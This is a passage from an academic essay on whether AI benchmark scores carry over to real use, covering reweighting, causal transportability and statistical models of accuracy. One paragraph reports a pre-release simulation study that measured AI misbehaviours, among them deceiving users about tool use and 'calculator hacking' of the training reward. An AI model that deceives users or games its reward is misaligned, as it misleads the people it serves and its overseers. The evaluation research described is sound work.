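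Total scores can hide much of this detail. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant material to benchmark questions and compared the scores across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The average change on individual items had a median of 6.8 percentage points, but the total changed by a median of about 0.7 points because gains on some items cancelled losses on others.

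Reasoning from an earlier version of a model to a newer one resembles Reiss's inference from one chemical to a similar one. That inference relied on knowing that chemicals with similar structures act through the same mechanisms. Customers rarely know anything comparable about two versions of a language model, because the developer may have changed the training data or the surrounding software without telling them.

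### Where the comparison with animal studies breaks down

Reiss says that the claims at issue in extrapolation are "normally causal", but many claims about AI are not. "The model will answer 90% of our customers' questions correctly" predicts a frequency. To check it, a company needs a random sample of the questions and a reliable way of marking the answers, but no control group. "The model will cut our support costs" is causal, and testing it requires some idea of what the costs would have been without the model. Starting from the target makes sense for both claims, but each has different rival explanations.

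Reiss's explanation of why people start elsewhere fits benchmarks less well. He thought the only sensible reason to begin with rats was that researchers could learn about them more reliably. Companies often begin with benchmark scores because someone else has already paid for them. They can look at a benchmark before running a pilot without regarding it as a gold standard, so the charge of foundationalism doesn't apply to many ordinary benchmark users. It does apply to a manager who trusts a high score over the complaints of the staff who use the model.

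Benchmarks also differ from studies that use rats to learn about people, because the model tested may be exactly the one that a company buys. In that case, nobody has to show that the tested model and the purchased model work alike. But the company will also use components that a benchmark score for the model alone doesn't cover. The product in Reynolds's law firm, for example, also includes a legal database, search settings, a prompt, a drafting template, a citation checker and instructions for the reviewing lawyers.

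The biggest difference is that the target is often easy to study. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, quotes Steel's remark that extrapolation is worthwhile only when there are important limits on what researchers can learn from the target directly. Researchers can't ethically feed people a suspected poison, but usually nothing stops a company from trying a model on last month's bug reports. Once it has done so, it hardly needs the benchmark to judge how well the model handles such reports.

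Developers can come close to this before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with earlier ChatGPT models, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and compared these forecasts with the rates in real use. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

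The simulation did less well against the simpler assumption that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate on average. The assumption is simple induction, and it worked partly because many of the rates had changed little. Among the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in eight.

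It also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the reward a model receives in training. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, more than to changes in what users asked. So even a test built from real users' messages was a study system, and its results could not be assumed to carry over to real use.

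The extrapolator's circle returns in full when harms are rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries. A pilot of 1,000 queries would miss the problem 99.9% of the time, yet at a billion queries a day the model would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Even if the pilot is a perfect random sample of real use, finding no failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. As a remedy, Jones and colleagues propose another extrapolation, from the riskiest test queries to much larger numbers of queries.

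The same difficulty applies to decisions made before release. A regulator can't sample the effects of a release that hasn't happened, and may be unwilling to allow a dangerous one just to observe its effects. Khosrowi's officials had a similar problem with bed nets that nobody had handed out yet.

A good pilot can also go out of date because the system itself changes how people behave. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about open-ended conversation, where later questions depend on the model's earlier replies, the interface and the way people work. Past conversations alone therefore can't show what future ones will be like. In an example Trott recounts from Steel's book, an irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year, and at first both rich and poor villagers gained. But the first crop now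 had to be harvested quickly to make room for the second, so landowners began to rent harvesting machines, and the labourers lost wages. An evaluation that stopped after the first good harvests would have missed those lost wages.

### A bridge principle for scores

A score counts as direct support in Reiss's sense only if some background knowledge connects it with success in use. In an invented example, a trade association records 20 AI systems that its members have adopted, along with each system's earlier benchmark score.

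| | Scored above 80 | Scored 80 or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in use | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Failed in use | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 20 |

In this record, every system known to have succeeded scored above 80. This principle has the same form as the one about carcinogens. If a new system is going to succeed, we should expect it to score above 80, so a score of 85 supports the hypothesis that it will succeed.

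The support is feeble. Before anyone sees the score, the record suggests that the new system has a 40% chance of success, and a high score raises this only slightly:

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{high score})=\frac{8}{17}\approx 0.47$$

A low score would reduce the chance to zero if the association took its record at face value. The benchmark is useful for rejecting systems but nearly useless for approving them, because most of the systems that failed in use also passed it.

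Even the negative conclusion deserves some caution, since it rests on three systems. If scores had nothing to do with success, the chance that all three low scorers would be among the failures is

$$\frac{12}{20}\times\frac{11}{19}\times\frac{10}{18}\approx 0.19$$

A real record would probably be worse. Companies seldom adopt systems with low scores, and if the members had never adopted one, every success would automatically have scored above 80, making the principle true but worthless. Many of the 20 systems might also be built on the same few models, in which case they would not be 20 independent cases. Scores also rise over time, and once every new model scores above 80, the principle can't help anyone choose between them.

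A high score would be much stronger evidence of success if systems that fail rarely got one. If only two of the 12 failures had scored above 80, a high score would raise the chance of success to 80%. Reiss says animal evidence would need a stronger bridge principle of this sort before it could do more to justify claims about humans. To find one for benchmarks, researchers have to compare scores with later results across many systems, including systems that failed. People who ask about the external validity of benchmarks want that research too.

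### Arguing outward from the score

Most writers on benchmark validity start from the test. Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022), in *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, argued that researchers paid growing attention to whether results were sound on a single benchmark but too little to whether they held on others. They distinguished a *task*, such as answering questions about a text, from a *learning problem*, which is a particular dataset with a particular metric. They defined external validity as how far methods and findings generalize from one learning problem to another.

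Benchmarks have failed in several ways. Models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages did poorly on Reddit posts and newspaper articles. On some reading tests, models could predict the answer surprisingly well without seeing the question. BLEU and ROUGE, which automatically score translations and summaries, have correlated weakly with expert judgment. BLEU has sometimes contradicted it, so a system's score could rise while its output got worse.

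Liao and colleagues advised developers to use several datasets and metrics, and benchmark makers to check that simple tricks couldn't solve their tests. They left open how to measure the similarity of two datasets. Statistical measures of difference existed, but they could not replace the knowledge that news articles are more like social media posts than like medical journals. Guala had the same difficulty saying which similarities between animals and people are relevant. The definition Liao and colleagues use also doesn't require testing in the workplace, so a finding could meet it by holding on a dozen datasets without anyone having tried the system in use.

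Freiesleben and Zezulka give a fuller account, adapted from the theory of educational testing. Let $M(F)$ be the scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ the additional assumptions and $I$ the conclusion that someone wants to draw. The argument then has the form

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from the scores, list assumptions that would make it follow, and collect evidence for and against each assumption. They then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and repeat the process if necessary. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five common steps and give sufficient conditions for each, so that researchers don't have to start from scratch each time.

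| Step | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score holds for new items from the same source | Test data independent of the model; items drawn independently from one distribution; enough items |
| Extrapolation | The score holds on other relevant benchmarks | Similar performance on related problems and data; scores informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualization | The score holds for the task in general | The test captures the task; the data represent its categories; the metric reflects good performance |
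| Predictability | The best score is about the best that anyone could achieve | Varied models and enough data; no important factor left unmeasured |
| Decision | People should act on a rule based on the score | The rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

"Extrapolation" here means inference only to other benchmarks, which is narrower than its meaning in Steel or Reiss. For ImageNet, the evidence supports extrapolating the ranking of models but not their absolute scores, so Freiesleben and Zezulka restrict the conclusion to rankings.

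Their other case, the Fragile Families Challenge, is closer to Reiss's way of working, because they begin with a hypothesis about the world and ask which rival explanations of the scores remain. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Such outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, but the models may also have had too little to learn from, since the dataset had only 4,242 families and nearly 13,000 variables. Later interviews also found causes that the survey had missed, such as support from outside the immediate family, which helped explain why one child's grades were better than predicted. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions are very likely to be poor with the data typically available.

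The five steps do not include a separate step for a particular company or hospital. A user could treat the company's own cases as one more benchmark, or consider them when making the decision. But the conditions for the first four steps do not cover the people who will use the system, and whether a claim like the software company's comes true depends on them.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, focus more on the claim that a score is used to support. They consider a model that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It is a modest leap to conclude that the model can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but a much larger one, needing far more evidence, to conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. They also give a practical reason for working with existing tests, since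 nobody could build a new evaluation for every claim.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the argument-based approach gives too little help in deciding what "reasoning" means for a language model, and that researchers should work out how reasoning relates to other abilities, such as memory, before they build a test. The software company does not need to define reasoning, because its claim is about hours and faulty changes.

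### Sound studies that do not join up

A chain of inferences can fail even when every step is well supported. Reynolds calls this the *non-composition principle*. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences and $\mathrm{Warr}$ means that the evidence is good enough for the intended use, then

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1)\wedge\mathrm{Warr}(C_2)\not\Rightarrow\mathrm{Warr}(C_2\circ C_1)$$

where $C_2\circ C_1$ is the combined inference that runs through $C_1$ and then $C_2$.

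Sometimes there is a gap between the two inferences. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant documents, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from an application that finds its own documents. The application could still overlook a decisive case in a fifth of its memos. The first study didn't test searching and the second didn't count omissions, so multiplying 90% by 99% gives a meaningless number. Reynolds proposes an audit to catch such gaps by comparing where one study ends with where the next begins in five respects: the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

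Two studies can match in all five respects and still mislead when someone combines them. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ whether a draft is defective and $Z$ whether the memo is still defective after review. The prediction that the firm wants is

$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_d P(Z\mid D=d,B)\,P(D=d\mid B)$$

Studies of review usually give only $P(Z\mid D)$, averaged over all systems. This average is safe to use here if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score does not help predict whether review succeeds.

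In an invented example, a high-scoring and a low-scoring system each write 200 draft memos, of which 20 and 60 are defective. Reviewers catch 67 of the 80 defective memos, or 84%. If that rate applied to both systems, about 3 defective memos would remain from the high scorer and 10 from the low scorer. But reviewers catch only 10 of the high scorer's 20, which mostly have omissions, and 57 of the low scorer's 60, which mostly have invented citations. The high scorer therefore leaves 10 defective memos and the low scorer 3, which reverses the predicted order. So besides making the five comparisons, the audit has to check that the two studies' assumptions are compatible, carry their uncertainty through to the result, and account for any data they share.

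Something like the first failure has happened with real products. Vendors claimed their legal research tools were free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted legal sources. In a study that Reynolds cites, Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

In Reynolds's invented case, the Ontario firm avoids the chain by testing its own work. It takes 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employer must give. Before seeing the application's drafts, lawyers list the authorities each memo should cite. On termination clauses, 38 drafts have substantive defects but only one final memo does. The upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate for final memos is 2.35%, below the firm's limit of 3%, so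 the claim about that use stands. When the firm plants irrelevant cases among the search results, two final memos are defective and the bound rises to 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved under those conditions. On notice periods, 18 final memos are defective, and the firm has to reject the claim.

None of this shows whether the developer's benchmark predicted the results, because the firm tested only one system. Reynolds uses the term *replacement* to mean that the local study takes the place of the inference from the benchmark. *All models are local* (2023) proposes a similar change in medicine, with hospitals repeatedly checking models on their own patients.

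### Whether these approaches answer Reiss

Freiesleben and Zezulka have a good answer to the charge of foundationalism. They hold that even generalizing a score to new items from the same source depends on assumptions that need evidence, so they don't treat a score as trustworthy in itself. They also allow for degrees of support and for revising conclusions.

They do start with the score and work outward, which is the order Reiss objects to. But their framework only sets out what someone must show to argue from a score, and doesn't require claims about use to rest on one. Reiss's objection therefore applies to the habit of always starting with the score, which the framework may encourage but doesn't require. For example, a company could spend months checking each step from a public benchmark to real use when two weeks with its own bug reports would have answered the question.

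Reynolds comes closer to Reiss by making replacement an explicit option, and often a better one than completing the chain. The non-composition principle also reveals a gap in Reiss's calculation, because the rule to extrapolate only if $rq>p$ depends on the experiment's conclusion being the right starting point for the inference to the target. The legal examples show that it may not be, and then no value of $r$ or $q$ will help. Reynolds concedes that the argument-based approach can already accommodate the principle, because a complete argument would include the assumptions at each join. The audit is meant to make people look for those assumptions when the studies come from different organizations.

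Some people still have good reason to start with the score. The makers of a public benchmark have no single target, because thousands of buyers with different code and staff may consult the same ranking. They can't write down a claim for each buyer, but they can find out which changes in data, software or metric alter the ranking. That is a question about external validity, roughly as Liao and colleagues define it. A buyer who can run a pilot needs the answer less, while a regulator worried about a rare harm from an unreleased model may have no better evidence.

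## When a score can be carried to a new setting: statistical and causal conditions

A benchmark's total score is an average over the mix of tasks its makers included, and a company's own mix is usually different. A company that knows its mix and has the scores for each type of task can correct for this by weighting each score by that type's share of its own work.

In a hypothetical example, 80% of a test's 500 programming tasks are easy and 20% are hard, but only 30% of a company's tasks are easy.

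| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Test total (80% easy) | Company forecast (30% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 84.0% | 56.5% |
| Model B | 88% | 60% | 82.4% | 68.4% |

Model A wins on the test by 1.6 points, but the company should expect B to win by 11.9. The forecast multiplies the accuracy on each type, $a_k$, by that type's share in the target, $q_k$, and adds the results:

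$$\text{target accuracy}=\sum_k q_k\,a_k$$

B's weighted average is $0.3\times 88+0.7\times 60=68.4$. The company doesn't need to know its exact mix of tasks, because A scores higher than B only if more than about 74% of them are easy.

### Reweighting and its price

When there are too many types to list, researchers get the same result by weighting each test item. Let $p(x)$ be how common items like $x$ are in the test, $q(x)$ how common they are in the target, and $s_i$ equal 1 if the model solved item $i$ and 0 if it did not. The forecast is then

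$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,s_i,\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

In the example, each easy task gets a weight of $0.3/0.8=0.375$ and each hard one $0.7/0.2=3.5$.

Reweighting a test score for a new setting requires two conditions. Every type of task in the target setting must appear in the test, because otherwise $p(x)$ is zero for that type and its weight cannot be calculated. Accuracy within each type must also be the same in both settings. Researchers who generalize experiments from one population to another make the same two assumptions, with a treatment effect in place of accuracy, as Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) explain in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*.

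Reweighting also costs precision, because the forecast now rests mainly on the 100 hard tasks. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{500^2}{400\times 0.375^2+100\times 3.5^2}\approx 195$$

The 95% margin of error for model B therefore grows from about 3.3 points on the test to about 6.5 points in the forecast. B's lead is still larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 9.5 points if the two models' errors are independent.

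A gap in the test's coverage doesn't necessarily make it useless either. If a tenth of the company's tasks were in Java and the test had none, A's and B's accuracy on those tasks could each be anything from 0 to 100%. If the mix of the other 90% stayed the same, B would solve between 61.6% and 71.6% of all tasks and A between 50.9% and 60.9%. These forecasts are less precise, but B still does better in every case. If a fifth of the tasks were in Java, the ranges would overlap and the test results would no longer be enough to choose between A and B.

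### When tasks of the same type differ

The second condition is harder to judge. Some tasks in the invented test are hard because the logic is intricate, and others because the repair involves many files.

| Why the task is hard | Share of hard tasks in the test | Share of hard tasks at the company | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intricate logic | 80% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Many files | 20% | 70% | 40% | 20% |

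With these figures, B still solves 60% of the test's hard tasks but only 35% of the company's, which lowers its total there to 50.9%. The forecast was 17.5 points too high and wrongly put B ahead of A, which still gets 56.5%. The margin of 6.5 points did not account for this error because it was calculated assuming that the second condition held.

Someone who noticed the problem could correct the forecast by dividing the tasks into three types. But the test has only 20 tasks that are hard because of the number of files, and these would represent almost half of the company's work, so the effective sample size would fall to about 78. Dividing tasks into finer types makes the second condition easier to believe but the first harder to meet.

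Sometimes no division of the test will help. If the company's code is badly documented and every task in the test comes from well-documented projects, both models might do worse on tasks of every type, and the test results can't be used to estimate how much worse.

### Licences to transport

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of which differences between two populations matter and how to correct for them. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers in the tradition of Campbell and Stanley listed many threats to generalization but rarely stated the assumptions that would permit it. They write that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They call a causal effect *transportable* if researchers can calculate it for a new population from experiments in the old one and observational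 data from the new one.

Their main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the result for New York is

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $z$ is age, the asterisk marks New York, and $do(x)$ means that the researchers set the treatment to $x$ instead of letting people choose. The first term comes from the trial and the second from a census. This is the reweighting formula applied to an effect. Suppose a coding assistant saved junior engineers 30% of their time in a trial and senior engineers 5%. The trial had 60% juniors, so the average saving was 20%, but a firm with 20% juniors should expect 10%.

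Pearl and Bareinboim use a *selection diagram* to show when this formula is justified. It is an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, plus a node $S$ that points to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. For the two cities, the part that matters is

$$S\to Z\to Y\leftarrow X$$

where $X$ is the treatment, $Z$ is age and $Y$ is the outcome. The important feature is the missing arrow from $S$ to $Y$. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the cities do not differ in how people of a given age respond. Formally, $Z$ has to be *S-admissible*, which means that in the randomized trial, once $X$ and $Z$ are known, $S$ gives no further information about $Y$. If responses might differ for some other reason, such as the quality of local clinics, the researcher must add the arrow, and the formula no longer follows.

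The theory is most useful where reweighting looks reasonable but is wrong. In a second example, the researchers record language skill instead of age and find that New Yorkers' skills differ from Angelenos'. Skill has no effect on the outcome and only reflects age. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the trial result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted result may be wrong. Since nobody measured age, the data are the same in both cases, and the researchers can choose the right formula only if they know why skills differ. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion, not a statistical one.

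The label "hard" plays much the same role in the invented test as language skill does here. It reflects what makes a task difficult, and what makes a task difficult affects the two models differently. (Accuracy is not a causal effect, but Pearl and Bareinboim note that the method can carry statistical findings between populations too.)

In a third example, the treatment changes $Z$, as when a drug acts on the outcome partly through cholesterol. The correct weights then come from the values of $Z$ that people in the new population would have under treatment. This is likely to matter for AI, because people choose what to give a model. If the company's engineers kept the hard tasks and gave the model mostly easy ones, 80% of the model's tasks might be easy even though only 30% of the company's are. Model A would then be the better choice after all. The company could estimate the new mix from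 teams that already use such a tool, provided those teams didn't adopt it because their work was unusual.

At one extreme, $S$ points to every variable, so the two populations have no known mechanism in common and researchers have to study the target from scratch. At the other, observational data from the target may be enough to work out the effect without the experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim call such an effect "trivially transportable", and Reiss would say that nobody needed to extrapolate. Between these extremes, the experiment helps, but only if researchers know enough about the target to draw the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this is demanding, but reply that the diagram at least shows what knowledge is needed. Their reply is fair, since people who extrapolate without a diagram make the same assumptions less openly.

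### Four kinds of difference

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) builds on Campbell's list and divides the differences between a study and its target into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The table applies this scheme to the trial of the coding assistant.

| Dimension | Difference at the new firm | What must hold for the result to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | Fewer junior engineers | Engineers alike in the measured respects gain equally |
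| Treatments | A newer model, with a limit on daily use | The new version has the same effect as the old |
| Outcomes | The firm cares about faults that reach customers; the trial measured time | The effect on one equals the effect on the other |
| Contexts | Every change needs a security review | The firm differs only in measured features, and their influence on the effect is known |

Reweighting addresses the first row of the table. For treatments and outcomes, Egami and Hartman think the assumptions are much harder to defend after a study is over, so they advise researchers to make both as close to the target as possible before the study begins.

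Whether a factor belongs to the population or the context depends on whether it varied within the study. If some engineers in the trial faced security reviews and others did not, the researchers can compare the two groups and reweight the results. If none did, the review is part of the context, and the trial contains no information about its effect.

Egami and Hartman also distinguish generalizing the size of an effect from generalizing only its direction, which requires weaker assumptions. A firm deciding whether an assistant is worth its price needs to know the size of its effect, but the direction of the difference is enough for a firm that has already paid for two assistants and is choosing which to use.

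Running the trial in several places helps with contexts, but a few places are not enough to separate the effects of many differences between them. Boyarsky and colleagues consider a policymaker who wants to use experiments with small loans in six countries to predict the loans' effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The analysis includes nine terms for differences between countries, such as interest rates, loan sizes and promotion. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the nine influences remain unknown. Recruiting more borrowers in each country would make each country's result more precise but would not add any comparisons between countries. SWE-bench Verified has a similar limit, since its dozen projects provide at most 11 independent comparisons of anything that varies only from project to project, such as the quality of the documentation.

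Boyarsky and colleagues respond by calculating a range instead of a single forecast. Their simplest example also works for a coding assistant. Suppose the assistant saves one hour a week at a firm with neither staff training nor automated tests, and 2.2 hours at a firm with both. Together, the two features add 1.2 hours. A third firm has training but no automated tests. The first two results don't show how much of the 1.2 hours is due to training, so on their own they put no limits on the third firm's saving. If the third firm assumes that neither feature changes the saving by more than an hour in either direction, training adds between 0.2 and 1 hour, and the firm should expect to save between 1.2 and 2 hours.

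The method assumes, without testing, that the influences of the features add together. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding further assumptions one at a time and reporting how far each narrows the range, so that readers can see how much the result depends on each one.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

So far the accuracies in the examples have been treated as known. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report on how to estimate them, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

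The two can have nearly the same value but different uncertainty. Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers may run each of $n$ questions $r$ times. The variance of the average score, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{n\,r}$$

where the first term reflects differences between questions and the second reflects inconsistency on the same question. For benchmark accuracy only the second term counts, since the questions are fixed.

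Suppose one model always solves the same 400 of 500 tasks, and another has an 80% chance of solving each task. The first model's benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy has a margin of 3.5 points, which repeating the test doesn't reduce. For the second model, both margins are 3.5 points after one run and about 1.1 points after ten.

According to NIST's *New Report*, an online summary, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models' results on the table questions varied less across repeated attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. A single attempt at a table question is therefore better evidence of whether a model can answer that question, but weaker evidence of how it will do on the next one.

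The statistical model that Keller and colleagues recommend is a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the chance $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the question's easiness $\beta_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+\beta_i$$

The method treats the easiness values as random draws from a wider population of questions and averages over that population to get the generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates were similar to plain averages and had narrower margins of error, but it required more assumptions. NIST points out that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a model that is reliably better on a particular test may not be reliably better on similar questions.

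Generalized accuracy still concerns similar questions, so it supports no broader an inference than the holdout method does. NIST also found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A company that sorts its tasks by how hard they look to its engineers may therefore be reweighting scores by the wrong task types.

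### Predicting results on new tasks

The equation above comes from *item response theory*, which test designers developed for examinations. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that even a version that lets ability count for more on some questions than on others predicts that the abler model is more likely to succeed on every question. The equation therefore cannot describe the invented example, where model A is better on easy tasks and model B on hard ones. The paper's alternative gives each model and each question a position in an abstract space and uses the distance between them in the prediction, which allows one model to do better on some questions and the other model on others.

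A single number per model can nevertheless predict much of the variation in performance on another measure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks to fit a capability value for each model and a difficulty value and slope for each benchmark. They then used the capability values to predict the models' *time horizons*, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest, where the capability value accounted for 85% of the variation. Scores on individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

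Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test involving images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies specialize. A single overall score omits such specialization, which matters to someone choosing between a Claude and a Gemini model for a coding job.

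A more detailed approach is to rate each question by what it demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and length, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. A language model used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand (4) exceeds its ability on that scale (2).

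Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each of 15 language models. It estimates the model's chance of success on a question from the demand levels and from how easily someone could guess the answer. They compared it with a predictor based on the words in the question and with a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction. The table gives the probability that each predictor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

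| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Words in the question | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

A benchmark average would score 0.5 in every row because it predicts the same chance of success for every question. On benchmarks left out of training, the chances predicted from demand levels were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. This error matters most to a company forecasting its overall success rate, but the figures in the table are more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over to AI.

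This is reweighting with much finer types, and it depends on the same two conditions. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline on new benchmarks to a failure of the first condition, because their 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered. They expect broader training data to restore the accuracy, but they haven't shown this. The decline was largest for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and few questions were hard enough to make such models fail. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the problem is probably worse now unless someone adds harder questions.

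Other methods have passed narrower tests. *Beyond Scores* (2026) also links each question to the abilities it requires, and reports better predictions than its baselines both within three mathematics benchmarks and from each one to the others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "abilities" extracted by common statistical methods often reflect little more than a model's size. Treating size as a separate influence on ability gave better predictions for tasks held out of the analysis. The common methods are therefore especially risky for choosing among models of similar size, because a stand-in for size can't distinguish them.

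In all of these studies the new tasks were test questions with known answers, and nobody was using the models for work.

### Checking the conditions in advance

Before collecting data from the target setting, researchers can check whether accuracy within a task type is stable across the sources they already have. They can leave out one project or benchmark, forecast its result from the others, and compare the forecast with the actual result. If model B solved 70% of the hard tasks from some projects and 20% from others, the company would know that "hard" was too crude a type. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence that the type is adequate, because the available projects may resemble one another more than any of them resembles the company's code.

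The company can learn more from a sample of its own tasks, even without graded answers. By sorting last month's bug reports into types, it can estimate each type's share, check whether the test covers every type, and calculate the effective sample size. It can't learn from these reports how the mix will change once engineers start choosing which tasks to give the model.

Ungraded tasks also can't show that the models do equally well on the company's tasks of each type, or that passing automatic tests means the same thing there as elsewhere. To check this, the company has to grade some results, though perhaps not many. Suppose it tries model B on 60 of its own hard tasks and B solves 21, or 35%. A result that low would be very unlikely if the benchmark's 60% applied to these tasks. The company could then keep the benchmark figure for easy tasks, use its own for hard ones, and forecast a total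 of 50.9%, with a margin of about 8.5 points. The forecast of 56.5% for A is inside that margin, and it relies on a figure for hard tasks that the company hasn't checked. The company should therefore run A on the same 60 tasks before choosing.

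## Experiments that change the test data or the way the model is reached

Reweighting a score works only if the model does equally well on tasks of the same type in testing and in real use. Researchers can test assumptions like this by changing one condition and scoring the same model again. They have mostly changed the test data, how questions reach the model, or the clues that let a model tell a test from real use.

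### Rebuilding a test from the same source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to change as little as possible. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes of tiny images, by collecting pictures from the original sources and repeating the original labelling procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. Under the contest's five-guess rule it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

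The drop could have come from three places:

$$A_S-A_{S'}=(A_S-A_D)+(A_D-A_{D'})+(A_{D'}-A_{S'})$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $S$ is the old test set, $D$ is the population of images behind it, and the primes mark the new versions. The first term is the effect of overusing the old test set, since developers had spent years choosing models partly by their scores on it. The second is a difference between the two populations of images. The third is luck in drawing the new sample, which can't explain much because with 10,000 new images the margin of error is at most about one percentage point.

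To separate the first two terms, Recht and colleagues compared weaker, mostly older models with stronger, mostly newer ones. Developers of the newer models had had more chances to tune them to the old test, so if overuse were to blame, those models should have lost more. They lost slightly less. On ImageNet the relation was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2$$

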